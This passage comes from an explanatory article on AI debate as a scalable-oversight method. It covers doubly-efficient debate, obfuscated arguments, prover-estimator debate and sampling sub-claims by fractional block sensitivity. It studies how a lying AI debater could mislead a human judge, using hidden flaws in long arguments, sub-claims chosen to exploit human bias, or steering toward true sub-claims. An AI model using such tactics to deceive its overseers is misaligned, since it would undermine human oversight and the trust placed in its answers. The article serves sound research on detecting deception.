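Completeness protects Alice only if she makes no mistakes. Suppose her conclusion is true, but at each step she has an independent one-in-a-million chance of predicting human judgment wrongly. In a record of a million steps, she has about a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake, and Bob can win by pointing to it even if it doesn't affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may assume AI systems are more accurate than they are, and ask whether a protocol could work when the debaters' predictions are only approximately right.

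Human mistakes cause a similar problem. Suppose Alice's record is flawless, but people would misjudge one of its million steps. A random check would almost never land on that step, but a dishonest Bob who knows about the error can name it every time. An opponent who chooses where to check can therefore exploit human errors as reliably as he can expose Alice's lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' slides for ICML list this problem as future work.

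Chen and colleagues study computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. This robustness doesn't help Alice in the full-record protocol, where a single wrong answer at the named step would decide the debate against her even if her conclusion would still hold with thousands of wrong answers.

### Human judgments that vary

People also disagree with one another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this with an oracle that answers at random, as if the verifier picked a random person from a crowd each time it asked. Each question then has a probability of being answered yes instead of a single correct answer.

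Irving and colleagues had already noticed that halving fails when a computation includes chance. Suppose a simulation is meant to toss 1,000 fair coins, but Alice makes up the results and reports that every coin came up heads. Bob can't name a wrong step, because any single toss could have come up heads, even though the probability of 1,000 heads is only 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>.

The 2023 protocol stops her by separating the probability from the draw. For each step of the program:

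1. Alice states the probability that the step's result is 1, or yes.
2. Each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1, given by a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the other number.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the step's result is yes.
4. Bob may stop the debate at this point if Alice's probability is wrong.

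If Alice says 0.75 and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43, which becomes 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the result is yes. The draw is fair if at least one debater is honest, because adding a truly random number to any fixed number gives a random result. Alice can therefore lie only about the probability. If Bob stops the debate, the verifier asks many people the question and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. If Bob never stops it, the verifier accepts the last result in the record without asking anyone.

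Alice might misstate thousands of probabilities by amounts too small for Bob to detect, and together these errors could reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore applies only to programs that limit the effect of small errors. A program is *K-Lipschitz* if changing every answer's probability by at most some small amount changes the probability of a final yes by less than *K* times that amount. If *K* = 1, Alice can't shift the final probability by 1/150 unless at least one of her stated probabilities is off by 1/150 or more, which is a large enough error for Bob to point to.

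Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average of many yes-or-no answers with their XOR, which records whether the number of yeses is odd. Suppose 1,000 people answer and each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being recorded wrongly. The average shifts by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. The XOR comes out wrong about 43 percent of the time, which makes it nearly useless. No single step in such a calculation causes this unreliability, so an opponent can't correct it by pointing to one step.

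For a *K*-Lipschitz program of *T* steps, honest debaters need time O(*K*²*T* log *T*) and the verifier makes O(*K*²) oracle queries. A true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, so the majority result of roughly 130 debates would be right about 99 percent of the time. Doubling *K* quadruples the human work. The saving in human work disappears as *K* approaches the square root of *T*, so for a program of a million steps *K* has to be far below 1,000.

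The number of queries doesn't depend on the length of the program, but it is very large. The verifier takes 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up and the logarithm is natural. With *K* = 1 that is almost 20 million answers to one question, and Alice's probability has to come within 1/600 of the share who say yes. An ordinary survey would need around 260,000 answers to estimate a share near 3/4 with that precision. Running the program directly, with a person answering each question once, would take at most *T* judgments, so the protocol as written saves human effort in a disputed debate only when the program needs more than 20 million judgments. These constants are suitable for a proof, but the researchers advise readers to trust the somewhat different ones they used when they checked the theorem in Lean, a programming language for computer-verified mathematics.

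Other choices of constants might reduce the number a lot, but Bob would still have to catch small errors. With *K* = 1, the proof requires Bob to object almost every time Alice's probability is off by 1/200, such as when 75 percent of people would say yes and Alice writes 75.5 percent.

### Writing out the whole argument

Bob can find the flaw in polynomial time because Alice has written down every step, including the flawed one, and a human could in principle have checked each of them. The protocol's main drawback is that Alice has to produce the whole record and Bob has to go through it, even though the verifier reads almost none of it.

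Some arguments may have no human-checkable form of a practical length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post on the 2023 work, considers a counterargument. Human judgment and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists widely believe that any reasonable computation can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. A human-checkable version should therefore exist and be only polynomially longer, but that can still be too long to be practical. If an AI system's argument takes a million steps and the human version takes the square of that, Alice has to write a trillion steps. The post gives the example of a model that learned efficient shortcuts in training, when the justification for those shortcuts is as long as the entire training dataset.

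The remedy is to expand only the disputed step. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that make sense to an AI system, and each would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a human. A full record that a human could check would have a million steps. With recursion, Alice writes the 1,000 top-level steps, Bob names one, Alice writes its 1,000-step justification, and Bob names a step in that, so Alice writes only 2,000 steps. The saving depends on Bob's first choice, which he makes before Alice has justified any step. He has to rely on his own knowledge to identify the false step, whereas with the full record he could have checked each justification.

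### Reading 13 bits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues determine how much of the full written record the verifier has to read for problems without human judgment. Their debaters have unlimited computational power. The analysis counts every bit the verifier reads, whether from the debate or the original input, but not the length of the debate.

Suppose Alice claims that a circuit of 1,024 gates outputs 0 on some input when the true output is 1. She writes down a value for every gate. If every value followed from its gate's inputs, the whole list would be correct and would end in 1. So either she has written 1 for the output, which contradicts her claim, or at least one value doesn't follow from its gate's inputs. Bob looks for such a gate and finds gate 421, an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 for which Alice has written 1.

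Bob writes the gate's number in binary, 0110100101, which takes ten bits because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. The verifier reads those ten bits and Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, 13 bits in all. The circuit's layout specifies that gate 421 should compute AND, and 1 AND 0 is 0, but Alice gave the gate the value 1, so she loses. For a circuit with *s* gates, the verifier reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

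The debaters can also walk through the circuit without writing out its values. Alice starts at the output gate, which she says is 0. If it is an AND gate, she points to an input that she says is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob points to one of its inputs that he says is 1, and they continue until they reach a bit of the original input. The verifier reads the path and then that bit, for a total of one bit more than the circuit's depth. A balanced circuit of 1,023 gates with depth 10 therefore requires 11 bits. For a much deeper circuit, with about a million gates and a depth of 1,024, the verifier reads 1,025 bits, compared with only 23 if the debaters write out the values.

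### Checking the judge's own work

The gate protocol can also check the verdict of a debate. Suppose Alice and Bob finish a long debate, and the rules for judging it form a known circuit. Alice writes out the value of each gate in that circuit, and Bob names one that is wrong, so the verifier doesn't have to read the whole debate and run the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *cross-examination lemma*. If the judging circuit has *m* gates, the verifier reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits, however long the debate was.

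The lemma combines with DEBATE = PSPACE to give the paper's main theorem, that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of functions with debate query complexity O(log *n*), where *n* is the input length in bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the size of the input. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, and that judge is a circuit of polynomial size. The logarithm of a polynomial in *n* is O(log *n*), so reading O(log *n*) bits is enough. Conversely, any problem for which O(log *n*) bits are enough is in PSPACE/poly. A verifier that reads so few bits can reach only polynomially many positions over all its possible runs, so the debaters can leave out the parts it never reads, and the hint can contain a complete table of what it does.

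The number of bits can't fall much further. Suppose the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input. A verifier that reads 19 bits, choosing each position based on what it has read so far, can reach at most 2<sup>19</sup> − 1, or 524,287, positions across all possible runs. It could never check the remaining positions, which make up almost half the input, so it needs to read at least 20 bits. The paper's conclusion gives about 20 as the number of queries needed for a million-bit input, whatever the problem. But 20 is the minimum, and the number rises with the size of the judging circuit. A circuit with *n*³ gates would bring it to 63. This is still tiny, and mathematicians are a long way from proving that any natural problem needs many more than the minimum. A proof that some problem in NP requires log₂ *n* + 6 bits would imply that its circuits need at least 8*n* gates, while the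 best lower bound known for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

Randomness doesn't help the verifier much either. If it may be wrong up to a third of the time, it still has to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits, which is 17 for the million-bit input. The proof uses pairs of inputs that differ in a single bit and have opposite answers. For each pair, it constructs one debate that fits both inputs, so the verifier can tell them apart only by reading the bit that differs. If the verifier reads fewer than log₂ *n* − 3 bits, it misses most of these differing bits, however it chooses which positions to read.

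That limit comes from having to read the input. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in 1995 that, for every problem in PSPACE, a verifier with random coins can judge a suitable debate by reading only a constant number of its bits. This count excludes reading the input, so their result is compatible with the limit. Drucker later made such debates much shorter. The 1995 construction relies on the PCP theorem, which fails when the computation includes calls to human judgment, so it offers no way of saving human effort in AI debate.

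Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the logarithmic bound is encouraging for human oversight. The benefit is clearest when the task already has a precise form. Ten of the 13 bits in the example are an address that a computer can follow, which leaves the human one small check. The cross-examination lemma is harder to apply to people, because a human judge has no known circuit whose gates Alice could write out. The paper's open problems include opaque verifiers such as large language models, human judgment as an oracle, and debaters of limited power.

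### Finding the flaw

All these theorems let Bob choose what the judge checks and assume that an honest Bob chooses well. In the 2018 model, he can search without limit. In doubly-efficient debate, he reruns a computation that Alice has written out in full, and he can accurately predict how people would answer each question. In the circuit protocol, he evaluates the gates and compares his values with Alice's. The probability of catching a lie can't exceed the probability that Bob finds it, and if he always overlooks a certain kind of flaw, repeating the debate won't expose it.

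The follow-up post illustrates what this demands with the case of Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted laws for New York State. According to Robert Caro's biography, *The Power Broker*, Moses gave himself enormous power by placing a few key phrases in bills, and the legislators who sponsored and passed the bills didn't realise what they had done. An opponent could have exposed him by pointing to a single clause, but would have needed to know the law as well as Moses did to find it.

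Training two copies of the same model against each other is meant to provide such an opponent. Irving and colleagues expect this to keep the debaters evenly matched, but warn that if Alice is too strong, she may tell lies that Bob can't refute. They also describe how Bob could lose his skill during training. Once both debaters learn to be honest, they have no lies to expose and forget how to expose them. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Practising against opponents saved from earlier in training sometimes prevents such cycles.

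Bob's skill matters even more after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues envisage the debaters still running the protocol when the system is in use, but without human judges. Users trust Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection, so if he misses a flaw, they can't tell the flawed answer from a correct one.

Bob may still lose even if he is as capable as Alice. He can sometimes tell that her conclusion is false because he reached a different answer using another method, or because it contradicts something he knows. But to win, he has to name the step where her argument goes wrong, and in an obfuscated argument neither of them can work out which step that is.

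## Theorems for flaws that neither debater can locate

An obfuscated argument rests on many steps, a few of which are wrong, and is too long for anyone to find a wrong one by spot-checking. Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem in trials with human debaters and described it in *Debate update* (2020). Even when Bob knows that the conclusion is false, he can honestly say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

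### A number that nobody can factor

The standard example is a composite number too large to factor. RSA-2048 has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes, which no known method can find in a practical amount of time. Yet a computer can quickly show that the number is composite. If *p* is an odd prime, then 2<sup>*p*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. Dividing 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version, works on numbers with hundreds of digits.

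Suppose Alice claims that a composite number is prime. She splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. If the number is 8,051, which is 83 × 97, she only has to cover the numbers up to 89, because the smaller of two factors can't exceed the square root.

| Alice's sub-claim | Truth |
|---|---|
| No factor from 2 to 23 | True |
| No factor from 24 to 45 | True |
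| No factor from 46 to 67 | True |
| No factor from 68 to 89 | False, because of 83 |

Bob names the last interval, and Alice splits it into smaller ones. After a few rounds, she has to defend the claim that 83 doesn't divide 8,051, which a single division shows to be false.

With RSA-2048, Alice can make the same argument just as easily, but Bob can't answer it. The range has about 2<sup>1024</sup> candidates, so with four intervals at each step the debate takes about 512 steps to reach a single number. Both debaters know from the Miller–Rabin test that one of the four intervals contains a factor. If Bob could reliably tell which, he could factor RSA-2048 by choosing that interval at each step. If he guesses, his chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 2<sup>1024</sup>.

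A full written record of the computation, as in the circuit protocol and doubly-efficient debate, would expose the flaw, but here Alice would have to write out about 2<sup>1024</sup> divisions. Recursion lets her avoid writing them out, which makes obfuscation possible.

The follow-up post to the 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate formalizes this by adding a second oracle, which represents what the debaters know and can answer yes, no or "don't know". Alice is supposed to report its answers, but she can write a definite answer wherever the oracle returns "don't know". If exactly one of her *t* answers is wrong, the oracle doesn't help Bob find it, and he has to expand all *t* of them.

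### Honest arguments that look the same

One possible fix is to let Bob win by showing that a flaw exists, even if he can't point to it. But a dishonest Bob could then claim that a long, correct argument has a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano identify this as the core of the problem. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very probably sound, and another who says it must be wrong somewhere.

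Checking a few steps hardly helps. If a false argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random finds the flaw 2 percent of the time. The other 98 percent of the time, the judge sees 20 correct steps, as it would in a true argument. A judge who then trusts Alice accepts false claims, and one who trusts Bob rejects true claims with long proofs.

The factoring example is easier than most, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that it would cause trouble in practice. An honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof of a primality test, so Bob's failure to find a factor means little. They worry more about a general recipe for building such arguments in ordinary language. Alice picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50 percent likely if her answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like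 something an honest debater would say and has to be substantial enough to support her answer. She then repeats this for the next part of the argument.

If her answer is wrong and she uses ten such sub-claims, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. She has almost certainly assumed at least one false sub-claim, which makes her wrong answer easy to defend, and she doesn't know which sub-claims are false.

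A judge can't distrust every long argument in which each step has to be right, because honest arguments often have that form too. An expert may know an answer through concepts built up over years of experience. To convince a layperson, the expert has to replace those concepts with a long chain of simple steps, and may be unable to say quickly whether each step is correct.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate loses most of the power established by the PSPACE theorem when the debaters have limited computation. If both debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which a single prover can give a proof that an efficient randomized verifier can check. On this view, the debate is no more powerful than a written proof. If the developers can check enough steps to catch a rare flaw, they can instead have each debater write out its whole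 argument and run a checker over it.

### Asking Alice about a puzzle with a known answer

The follow-up post to the 2023 work also explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and cross-examines Alice, meaning that he questions a separate copy of her, which hasn't seen the debate. He asks the copy whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Because Bob knows the factors, he can expose a wrong answer. If the copy admits that it doesn't know, Alice probably can't answer the same kind of question about RSA-2048 either.

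This works only if Bob can produce puzzles that he has secretly solved and that Alice can't distinguish from the real one. If she notices a difference, she can say "don't know" to his puzzles and keep lying about hers. For some problems, Bob can't plant an answer. The post's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, for which finding even one puzzle together with its solution is hard. Even when Bob can plant an answer, the researchers had no proof that if Alice fails on his puzzle, she can't solve her own.

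### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to express the right amount of doubt about each sub-claim. Alice, the *prover*, chooses where the debate goes next, and Bob, the *estimator*, supplies probabilities. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain the rules informally, and the paper's formal version fills in the details:

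1. Alice answers the original question yes or no. Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier draws a yes or no with that probability, and Alice earns a small starting reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice breaks the current claim into *q* sub-claims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. These can depend on one another, so he can say, for example, that exactly one sub-claim is false.
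4. The verifier compares Bob's earlier probability for the current claim with the one that his new probabilities imply. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she earns the size of the difference multiplied by the round's stake. If they differ in the other direction, she loses that amount.
5. Alice picks the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth. It becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with a higher stake.
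6. After *d* rounds, a human judges the selected sub-claim. The human's answer, 1 for true or 0 for false, replaces the implied probability in step 4.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. In step 4, the verifier draws one set of true and false answers from Bob's probabilities and runs the aggregator on them, which gives the same reward on average as computing the implied probability exactly. In step 6, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence on which the human rules, so Alice can't tailor it to the path the debate took.

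If the outcome of a debate depends only on whether Alice's last sub-claim is true, a dishonest Alice who chooses the path can steer the debate to a true sub-claim and win. In prover-estimator debate, her reward for a true sub-claim is only the amount by which Bob underestimated its probability. If he thought it was 99 percent likely to be true, she earns one hundredth of the stake.

### One hidden flaw among eight

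Suppose Alice claims that a hard-to-factor number is prime and splits the range of possible factors into eight intervals, exactly one of which contains a factor. To keep the example short, the debate lasts two rounds and a human then checks the last interval. Bob knows the number is composite, so he gives her original claim a probability of 0, and she gets no starting reward.

In round 1, Bob says that exactly one of the eight sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 7/8 probability of being true. The eight can't all be true, which agrees with his original probability of 0, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison. If Bob had instead treated the sub-claims as independent, each with probability 7/8, the probability that all eight are true would be about 34 percent, and Alice could have predicted the inconsistency and collected a reward.

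Alice now picks an interval, says that 7/8 is too low, and splits the interval into eight again. Bob spreads his remaining doubt of 1/8 evenly over the smaller intervals, so he gives each a 63/64 probability of containing no factor. These numbers are consistent with his 7/8, so Alice again earns nothing. She picks one of the smaller intervals and again says that Bob's number is too low, and the human checks that interval.

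| The selected interval | Probability | Alice's reward, at a stake of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains no factor | 63/64 | 1/64 |
| Contains the factor | 1/64 | −63/64 |

Her average reward is zero. If she says that Bob's number is too high, the signs reverse and the average is still zero. If Bob had been required to name an interval in each round, he could only have guessed, and she would have won 63 debates out of 64. Here she still gains in 63 out of 64, but her loss in the other one equals those gains combined. In general, Bob's probabilities are off by 1/*q* after one such round and by 1/*q*<sup>2</sup> after two, unless the debate reaches the flaw.

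The result depends on Alice knowing no more than Bob about where the factor is. If she knows and he doesn't, she picks an interval without a factor each time and earns 1/64 in every debate. When a claim needs all eight sub-claims to be true, the starting reward in a two-round debate is 1/512, so lying would earn her eight times the reward for giving the right answer.

The theorem deals with this by letting Bob run Alice's strategy while working out his own. If he finds that she always steers away from one interval, he can raise his doubt about that interval. In practice, this again requires two copies of the same model, or two similar models. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving says that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if they are similar and he can see her reasoning or her context.

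### Why an honest Alice wins

An honest Alice needs protection from a Bob who lies about probabilities, because he can hide a large error in his estimate of the main claim by spreading small errors over the sub-claims. Stability limits how much he can hide. The breakdown is *ρ-stable* if, whenever Bob's probability for the correct answer to each sub-claim is off by at most ε, these probabilities put the main claim's probability off by at most ρε.

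If a claim is the AND of two true sub-claims, Bob can give each a 10 percent chance of being false and say that they are never both false. The claim then has a 20 percent chance of being false, so ρ is 2. With eight sub-claims, ρ is 8. If the claim is instead the OR of two true sub-claims, it is false only when both are false, which has a probability of at most 10 percent, so ρ is 1.

The verifier fixes ρ before the debate and multiplies the stake by ρ each round. In a two-round debate with ρ = 2 and a final stake of 1, the starting reward is 1/8 and the two rounds have stakes of 1/4 and 1/2. Suppose Alice truthfully answers yes, and each claim in her argument rests on two true sub-claims. An honest Bob would give her answer a probability of 1, and she would collect 1/8.

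Bob says 0.2 instead. This cuts her average starting reward to 0.025 and saves him 0.1. Alice says that his number is too low, and he has to decide whether to keep lying. To make 0.2 look consistent, he gives each of her two sub-claims a probability of 0.6, which halves his error from 0.8 to 0.4. In the next round he can halve it again. But the stakes have doubled each time:

| When Bob's lie ends | His error by then | Stake | Alice earns |
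|---|---|---|---|
| He gives true probabilities in round 1 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 0.2 |
| He gives true probabilities in round 2 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| The human contradicts him | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

He loses 0.2 whenever the lie ends, twice what it saved him. Alice collects 0.225 in all, more than if he had been honest.

Now suppose each claim rests on eight true sub-claims joined by AND, but the stakes still only double each round. Bob can divide his error by eight in each round, from 0.8 to 0.1 and then to 0.0125. When the human contradicts him, he loses 0.0125 after saving 0.1, so he gains by lying. The verifier can prevent this by multiplying the stakes by eight each round, but this shrinks the starting reward. In a six-round debate, that reward would be 1/8<sup>7</sup>, or about one two-millionth, of the final stake. Such a small difference between honest and dishonest play would be very hard to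 detect in training.

Training therefore depends on arguments with a low ρ. Prover-estimator debate needs about ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates to produce a useful signal, compared with about *q<sup>d</sup>* if Bob picked sub-claims at random. With *q* = 10 sub-claims per step, *d* = 6 steps and ρ = 2, it needs about 64 debates instead of a million.

Bob can keep a lying Alice's average gains close to zero whether or not her argument is stable and whether or not anyone can answer her sub-claims. In the factoring example, his defence worked even though her argument was an AND with a single hidden flaw. Without stability, a truthful Alice may not earn the reward she deserves, so the protocol becomes less useful but remains safe. Developers can detect this failure by watching her average payoff, which falls below a known threshold when she has no suitable arguments.

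### What the theorem guarantees

Completeness requires a stable breakdown and an Alice who can answer every sub-claim in it correctly. When both conditions hold, she earns at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. Irving points out that without the second condition, one could re-express any problem as a polynomial over a finite field, as in arithmetization, and treat its values at many points as independent evidence. The argument would be stable, but the debaters wouldn't know most of those values.

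Soundness applies on average over a collection of questions. For each strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to at most the fraction of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, plus a small error η. In the two-round debate with ρ = 2, an Alice who is always right earns at least 0.125, while one who is right 80 percent of the time earns at most 0.1 plus η. A more accurate Alice earns a higher reward as long as η is small enough.

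These bounds determine what happens at a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy first and the other (Bob) finds the best response. If each of the two completeness conditions fails on at most 1 percent of questions, and training comes close enough to equilibrium, Alice answers fewer than 5 percent of questions wrongly. The theorem doesn't identify which ones, and on any single question the payoffs may favour a wrong answer. The researchers believe their approach can only give an average guarantee of this kind, but they haven't proved it.

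To approach the equilibrium, they recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against a well-prepared opponent. Most earlier debate experiments instead gave both debaters the same role, apart from the order in which they spoke.

The proof builds Bob's strategy by gradual correction. He starts by giving equal probability to every combination of true and false answers. If some test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth on average, he adjusts the probabilities to weaken that test. After a limited number of corrections, no such test remains, so Alice gains almost nothing from predicting the direction of his errors.

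Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. It proves that a reasonably small strategy exists but doesn't show how to find one, so developers have to hope that training will find it.

Even the size of the strategy is a problem when arguments have many parts. With *q* sub-claims there are 2<sup>*q*</sup> combinations of answers, and Bob needs a probability for each. The bound on the size of his strategy is proportional to

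*q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*<sup>2</sup> / η<sup>2</sup>,

where *n* is the length of the question. The factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is about a billion for ten sub-claims, and each further sub-claim multiplies it by eight. Halving η multiplies the bound by four. The theorem therefore treats *q* as a small constant. This fits badly with the need for stability, because the natural way to make a conclusion robust is to support it with a lot of evidence. A trained model might need far less than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't say how much less.

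### The 2026 correction

A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. The original version measured Bob's errors in *conditional* probabilities (his probability for each sub-claim given how the earlier ones turned out). The revision bounds his errors in *marginal* probabilities (his probability for each sub-claim regardless of how the others turned out).

For example, suppose a claim holds if at least two of three studies are sound, and all three are. If every one of Bob's conditional probabilities is within 0.1 of the truth, they imply at most a 2.8 percent chance that the claim fails. If only each study's overall probability must be within 0.1, Bob can say that the studies fail only in pairs, with a 5 percent chance for each of the three pairs. Each study then has a 0.9 probability of being sound, but the claim has a 15 percent chance of failing.

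Some of Bob's conditional probabilities here are badly wrong. For example, if the first study holds and the second fails, he says the third is certain to fail. The conditional definition doesn't limit the effect of these errors, because it applies only when all of his conditional probabilities are nearly right. Alice can't always challenge the large errors, because they appear only when the verifier's draw makes some study fail, which happens 15 percent of the time. In the other 85 percent, she finds no error above 0.1. Marginal probabilities don't depend on the draw, so she can always challenge the worst one.

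The corrected definition is stricter. Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, written before the revision, illustrates stability with an argument in which 90 percent confidence in each sub-claim leads to 95 percent confidence in the conclusion, so the probability of error falls from 10 to 5 percent. With marginal probabilities, this reduction isn't guaranteed, because Bob can always say that all the errors needed to overturn the conclusion happen together, with a probability of 10 percent. Any conclusion that some set of errors could overturn therefore has a ρ of at least 1.

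The revision also proves that stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues use to find the best odds for random selection.

### How many true claims have stable arguments

Brown-Cohen and Irving argued in 2025 that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Their construction follows John von Neumann's method of building reliable machines from unreliable parts, which repeats each operation and takes a majority vote. They don't know how often real questions have such evidence. A human judge must also be able to tell whether the evidence is independent, since ten studies using the same faulty dataset are hardly better than one.

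Mathematical proofs usually fail the test, because one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. The researchers suggest that debaters might prove their mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate only for questions that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence. It is unknown whether most important questions divide neatly into these two kinds.

Barnes, responding to Brown-Cohen and Irving, praised the theorem but said that it doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. It is easy to make a protocol sound by having it reject every argument that might be obfuscated, but it then also rejects true claims whose only arguments are long and fragile. Her example of knowledge that may lack a stable argument is translation by a model that learned two languages without seeing paired texts. The model may translate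 well but have no compact argument for choosing a particular word.

She would prefer a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would recognise a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so a long proof built from such lemmas deserves more trust than a list of intervals that supposedly contain no factors. Prover-estimator debate treats the two alike if they have the same ρ. Irving agreed with her that how much obfuscation matters in practice is an open question, and said that most debate experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it.

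Letting Alice choose the path also gives her a new way to exploit human error. Charlie Steiner gave the example of people who always judge unpleasant claims to be improbable. Alice can write sub-claims that trigger this bias and then steer towards them. If Bob predicts the biased answers, his probabilities may contradict each other, and if he doesn't, the human contradicts him. Alice can earn a reward either way. Irving replied that biased judgments can make the full tree of claims give the wrong answer even if someone checks all of it, and that debate is only a faster way of evaluating that tree. He hopes that some protocols can resist some kinds of systematic error, but the 2025 theorem does not guarantee this.

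### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models on the protocol. The prover and estimator started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is very small by current standards. They debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger commercial models judged the final sub-claims in place of a human. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The researchers updated the estimator every round to make its probabilities more accurate, and they updated the prover every fifth round.

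Neither model learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the eight-billion version trained for four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50 percent.

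Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute the theory, but they attribute the results to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn. The experiment can't establish such a mismatch, because a prover that can't write relevant sub-claims can't respond to the incentives, and a stronger model might. The training also departed from the protocol, because the estimator learned from labels marking sub-claims as true or false instead of from its winnings against the prover. Scalable oversight lacks reliable labels of that kind. The experiment didn't test obfuscation, because the researchers used shallow debates and built no arguments with hidden flaws.

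The difficulty of training is also one reason Li and colleagues want a different protocol. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way, so he has to keep adapting as she changes. They argue that training is much more stable when each debater has one honest strategy that works against every opponent. Their protocol provides such a strategy by returning the choice of sub-claim to Bob, who draws one at random and so no longer needs to know where the flaw is.

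## Theorems on sampling sub-claims at random

Random selection did badly in the tree of eight sub-claims because one false sub-claim was enough to make the conclusion false. In many arguments, though, the conclusion would survive a few errors. Anyone who falsely asserts such a conclusion must get many sub-claims wrong, so a random draw has a fair chance of picking one of them. Li and colleagues built a debate protocol on this idea, which draws sub-claims with probabilities that fit the argument's structure.

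Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator and on a limit, ρ, to how sensitive an argument may be. Alice says whether the original claim is true. Each level then has three steps:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into *q* sub-claims and marks each one true or false. The aggregator, applied to her marks, must give the answer she has already committed to, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her marks. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
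3. Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using odds that come from the same calculation. It becomes the current claim, and Alice has to defend the mark she gave it.

After *d* levels, a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the human agrees with her mark.

Bob needs only the aggregator and Alice's marks to do his part. He never has to say which sub-claims are true, so he can do it even when neither debater could find the flaw in Alice's argument. In the 2018 PSPACE debate, he had to know which sub-claim was false.

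### Fractional block sensitivity

A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims such that reversing Alice's marks on all of them would reverse the conclusion. When Alice defends a false claim, the sub-claims she marked wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them would make the aggregator return the true answer. Bob doesn't know which block it is, so he needs sampling probabilities that give him a good chance of checking a sub-claim from any sensitive block.

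He gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t<sub>i</sub>*, which can't be negative, and solves this problem:

minimize *t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub> + … + *t<sub>q</sub>*, where the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The smallest possible total is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the conclusion, and Bob compares it with ρ in step 2. In step 3, he draws each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

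Suppose a trial result counts as established if the data are genuine and at least two of three reanalyses confirm it. Alice marks all four sub-claims true. The smallest sensitive blocks are the data alone and each pair of reanalyses. The data therefore need a weight of 1, and each pair of reanalyses needs a combined weight of 1.

| Sub-claim | Weight | Bob's odds |
|---|---|---|
| The data are genuine | 1 | 40% |
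| Reanalysis A confirms the result | 1/2 | 20% |
| Reanalysis B confirms the result | 1/2 | 20% |
| Reanalysis C confirms the result | 1/2 | 20% |

The total is 2.5. If the result isn't established, either the data are forged or at least two reanalyses fail. In either case, Bob has at least a 40 percent chance of drawing a false sub-claim. If he drew each sub-claim with equal probability, he would check the data only 25 percent of the time, so Alice would do best to lie about them.

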